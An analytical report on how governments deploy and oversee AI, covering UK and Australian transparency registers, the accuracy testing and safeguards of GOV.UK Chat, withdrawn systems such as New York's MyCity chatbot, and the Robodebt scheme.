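The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports a survey of UK government bodies from autumn 2023. Of the 87 bodies that responded, 37 per cent had deployed AI, and they reported 74 uses between them. The office's 2024 summary of the survey, *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, puts the share piloting or planning AI at 70 per cent. The responses were self-reported and collected well over a year before the Playbook came out, so the survey shows the extent of AI use but not how well the bodies governed it.

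Figures on security controls come mainly from business surveys. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64 per cent of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. However, such a process could be anything from a full attack test to a form that no one reviews.

### Counting transparency records

The UK's register of algorithmic tools has grown quickly from a very low base. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticised departments for publishing only 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the total at 59 by early May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's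 AI policy website, put it at 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside count, listed 136 records from 73 public bodies in August 2026.

These totals mean little unless we know how many tools should be on the register. The government aimed for departments to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists this target as met. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the target excluded arm's-length bodies and tools that arrived after March. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* points out that many high-risk systems known to civil society groups were still missing from the register.

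The quality of the records is also uncertain. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found no checks by anyone outside the publishing body, no deadline for updates and no formal penalty for failing to register. Each organisation decides which changes are substantial enough to report.

One example is a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley Police developed to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The forces published a record in 2022, before the tool was in use, that listed 46 risk factors and the sources of the data. They promised to add an impact assessment before deployment. The project later went on hold, but as of 2025 the record contained neither the assessment nor any mention of the pause, so a reader would have assumed that the forces still planned to deploy the tool.

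China, by contrast, requires companies to register public-facing algorithms before launch, report changes within ten working days and cancel the registration within 20 if they close a recommendation service. Pi and colleagues doubt that the Chinese authorities can fully verify everything they receive, and the public sees only a brief summary of each entry. The British register is much more open, but a similar deadline for reporting closures would have dealt with the police record.

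### Reporting in Australia and the United States

Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to locate or contained little useful information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). Region (2026) reported both the findings and the government's decision to scrap a planned advisory body meant to help agencies adopt AI.

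The immigration department's statement disclosed that it used AI to predict risks in visa programmes. It did not make clear whether AI was also part of the tools the department used to prioritise a backlog of migration decisions about people's character, as Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported. Applicants in that backlog therefore could not tell from the statement whether AI had affected their case.

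US agencies publish inventories of individual AI uses, which makes growth easier to follow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the inventories of 11 agencies grew from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from better counting. The figures predate the 3 April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, so they cannot show how many uses agencies made compliant, waived or switched off. Those counts would be the best test of the American rule, because the rule is one of the few that require agencies to stop using AI that does not comply.

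### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers the public's questions from guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 and has since published enough for readers to follow the project from early failures to national release.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70 per cent of users in the first trial found the chatbot useful, but that its answers were not accurate enough for an official site. In a few cases the chatbot made things up, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS then widened access in stages.

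| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the web, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unannounced release in the app, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

Subject specialists and automated tools scored the answers. The team reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot, and answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope in the app pilot. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the requirements for published content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. GDS did not say how many were wrong, though a wrong answer matters more than an incomplete one to someone deciding whether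 to claim a benefit.

The chatbot also gave no answer to 12 per cent of in-scope questions. If the 90 per cent figure applies only to the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions received an accurate answer, nine received an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 received none. At those rates, the chatbot could have given up to about 1,300 faulty answers in seven weeks to the 15,000 questions from the unannounced release. The true number was probably lower because some questions would have been out of scope.

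Some of the other results are weaker than they look. GDS reported that 73 per cent of app users found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, but only 45 people answered the survey, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be between about 60 and 86 per cent. GDS also reported that the safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful or inappropriate replies. Even if those attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with about 0.6 per cent of such attempts succeeding. The count may also exclude attempts that nobody recognised.

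GDS made several changes between the early tests and the wider release, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes:

- A model now sorts incoming messages first, so that a greeting, a request for advice and a factual question each get a different kind of response.
- The chatbot asks a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous.
- If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages.
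- One set of safeguards blocks unsuitable questions, and a second checks each reply before the user sees it.

That last check slows replies, which took an average of 10.7 seconds. Users were happier when the team simulated faster ones. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of the safeguards.

GDS also worked with outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, which found the chatbot resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attack would fail. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the project used "independent evaluation" and named Anthropic as a partner in the attack testing. Anthropic supplies the model, so its part in the testing was useful but not independent.

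Once the chatbot is live, users do most of the checking. In its transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, DSIT explains under human review that users can see which pages an answer came from and should verify it there. Automated monitoring also flags possible problems for staff. Relying on users is reasonable for a service that only gives information, but the first trial found that some were inclined to skip the check. The results GDS published in March 2026 do not include how many users opened the links, which would be the obvious measure of this control.

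The privacy safeguards have a similar gap. The software rejects questions that contain common types of personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and the team keeps the remaining questions and answers for 12 months. Names and medical details have no fixed format, so a pattern check will usually miss them. People do volunteer personal data. A member of the public commented about a visa problem on the Government Digital Service's launch blog post, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and originally included a passport number.

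The record GDS published on 7 October 2025 was out of date by June 2026. It still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, after which the team would remove access. By then the chatbot had been officially open for weeks to users of an app with 563,000 registered accounts (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The standard's guidance gives a pilot going into full production as an example of a change that calls for an update. GDS runs both the standard and the chatbot, so it probably knew the guidance. The more likely explanation is that nobody had made updating the record a condition of launch.

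### Systems that governments withdrew

In 2015 the Home Office began using a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, based partly on nationality. The colour affected how closely officials examined an application, but officials still made the final decisions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. In August 2020, before the court had ruled, the Home Secretary stopped using it pending a redesign, without accepting the claim. Officials then handled new applications through an interim process that ignored nationality. Ending the tool did not by itself help people whom officials had already refused.

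New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise business owners. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and telling landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026, nearly two years after the report, that the city would close it, while he was looking for savings in the budget. It is not known how many business owners acted on the wrong advice.

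The Department for Work and Pensions stopped much earlier, dropping at least six AI prototypes, according to documents the Guardian obtained under freedom of information law and reported on in January 2025. One, called A-cubed, was meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work, and another, Aigent, to speed up disability payments. Officials described "frustrations and false starts" and the difficulty of making the tools reliable at scale. Dropping a prototype is often a sign that testing works, and it is far cheaper than withdrawing a live service, but the lessons are lost if other departments can't learn from them. Sanchez-Graells, in *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*, notes the Public Accounts Committee's finding that the government had no systematic way to bring together lessons from pilots, including failed ones.

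How long a faulty system survives seems to depend heavily on whether the people it affects can see what it did to them. Visa applicants in the red group didn't know the group existed. But when an algorithm graded school exams in England in 2020, students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions. They were soon protesting in the streets, and the government abandoned the algorithm that August, four days after A-level results came out.

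### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was designed to recover overpaid benefits, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. It is still one of the clearest examples of what happens when an agency removes human checks and then ignores warnings. The system compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

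Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, then works for 13 fortnights and earns A$26,000. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials also used averaging, but they generally investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, which went into full operation in 2016, the agency largely stopped doing this and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

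In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging in this way would probably not be lawful without a change in legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court. It accepted each result for the person who had appealed but kept sending the same kind of demand to everyone else. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a test case in the Federal Court was about to succeed.

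By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. It announced refunds in May 2020, and a class action later led to further compensation. A royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, heard from two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving debt demands. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

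The flaw was in the legal rule that the software applied, so more accurate software would not have fixed it. Tribunal members reviewing cases caught the error again and again, but no official had a duty to act on the pattern. A deployer can guard against this by treating every successful appeal as a possible sign of a fault in the system, and by deciding in advance how many successful appeals will lead it to pause the system.

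### What holds public bodies back, and how officials respond

AI tools depend on the systems that departments already run, and many of these are obsolete. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 per cent of central government systems were beyond their supported life. About a third of the 72 riskiest systems had no funding for repairs, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. In the National Audit Office's survey, 62 per cent of the bodies named access to good data as a barrier to AI. Old systems are also a security problem. If a 20-year-old case database offers only one all-purpose login, a department can't limit an AI tool to one team's files.

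The committee asked DSIT to identify which old systems to tackle first. DSIT rejected the committee's six-month timetable, and the committee wrote back in April 2026 that the department must already have enough information, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks parliamentary documents. DSIT replied that its 2024 data was incomplete and out of date, and that its severity scores were a poor guide to which systems wasted the most money (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). These are fair reasons not to publish a precise ranking of every system, but weaker reasons for delay, since the government had already identified 72 systems as the most dangerous.

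Other deadlines have slipped. In May 2026 DSIT moved its work on measuring the cost of old systems from January to autumn 2026, and its improvements to AI procurement from January to September. DSIT said the cost work was delayed by the time it took to find enough staff and money, as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

Skills are scarce, and the government doesn't know how many AI specialists it will need. Mian (2026), the top civil servant at DSIT, told the committee in July that digital, data and cyber staff make up about 5 per cent of the civil service, and that the aim is 10 per cent by 2030. The plan includes pay reform, apprenticeships and intensive courses for existing staff, but Mian admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The target also covers every kind of digital job, so the government could meet it and still lack people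 who can test a model against attacks or tell when one is drifting.

Suppliers hold much of the knowledge and bargaining power. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) warned that the public sector depends on a few large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) said that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find or prevent harm. A small council that signs a supplier's standard contract may be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

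The UK government agreed in October to develop a strategy against dependence on single suppliers, based on stronger in-house teams and open standards. It neither committed to using the break clause in the health service's data contract with Palantir nor ruled it out, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

It is also unclear who in government is responsible for fixing these problems. GDS sets the direction and reviews departments' progress twice a year, but departments choose their own digital projects and investments. The centre of government cannot produce annual figures for each department's spending on digital change because its financial systems don't allow it. The National Audit Office tried to strengthen internal scrutiny in May 2026 by publishing a guide for the committees that oversee audit and risk in each public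 body.

Parliament has had less success getting answers on security. In the same October response, the government promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems, but it declined to name the departments and public bodies that had not yet adopted basic practices for handling data safely. Publishing the names could help attackers, but without them, people who give their data to public bodies, and their MPs, cannot tell which bodies are ready to run an AI system.
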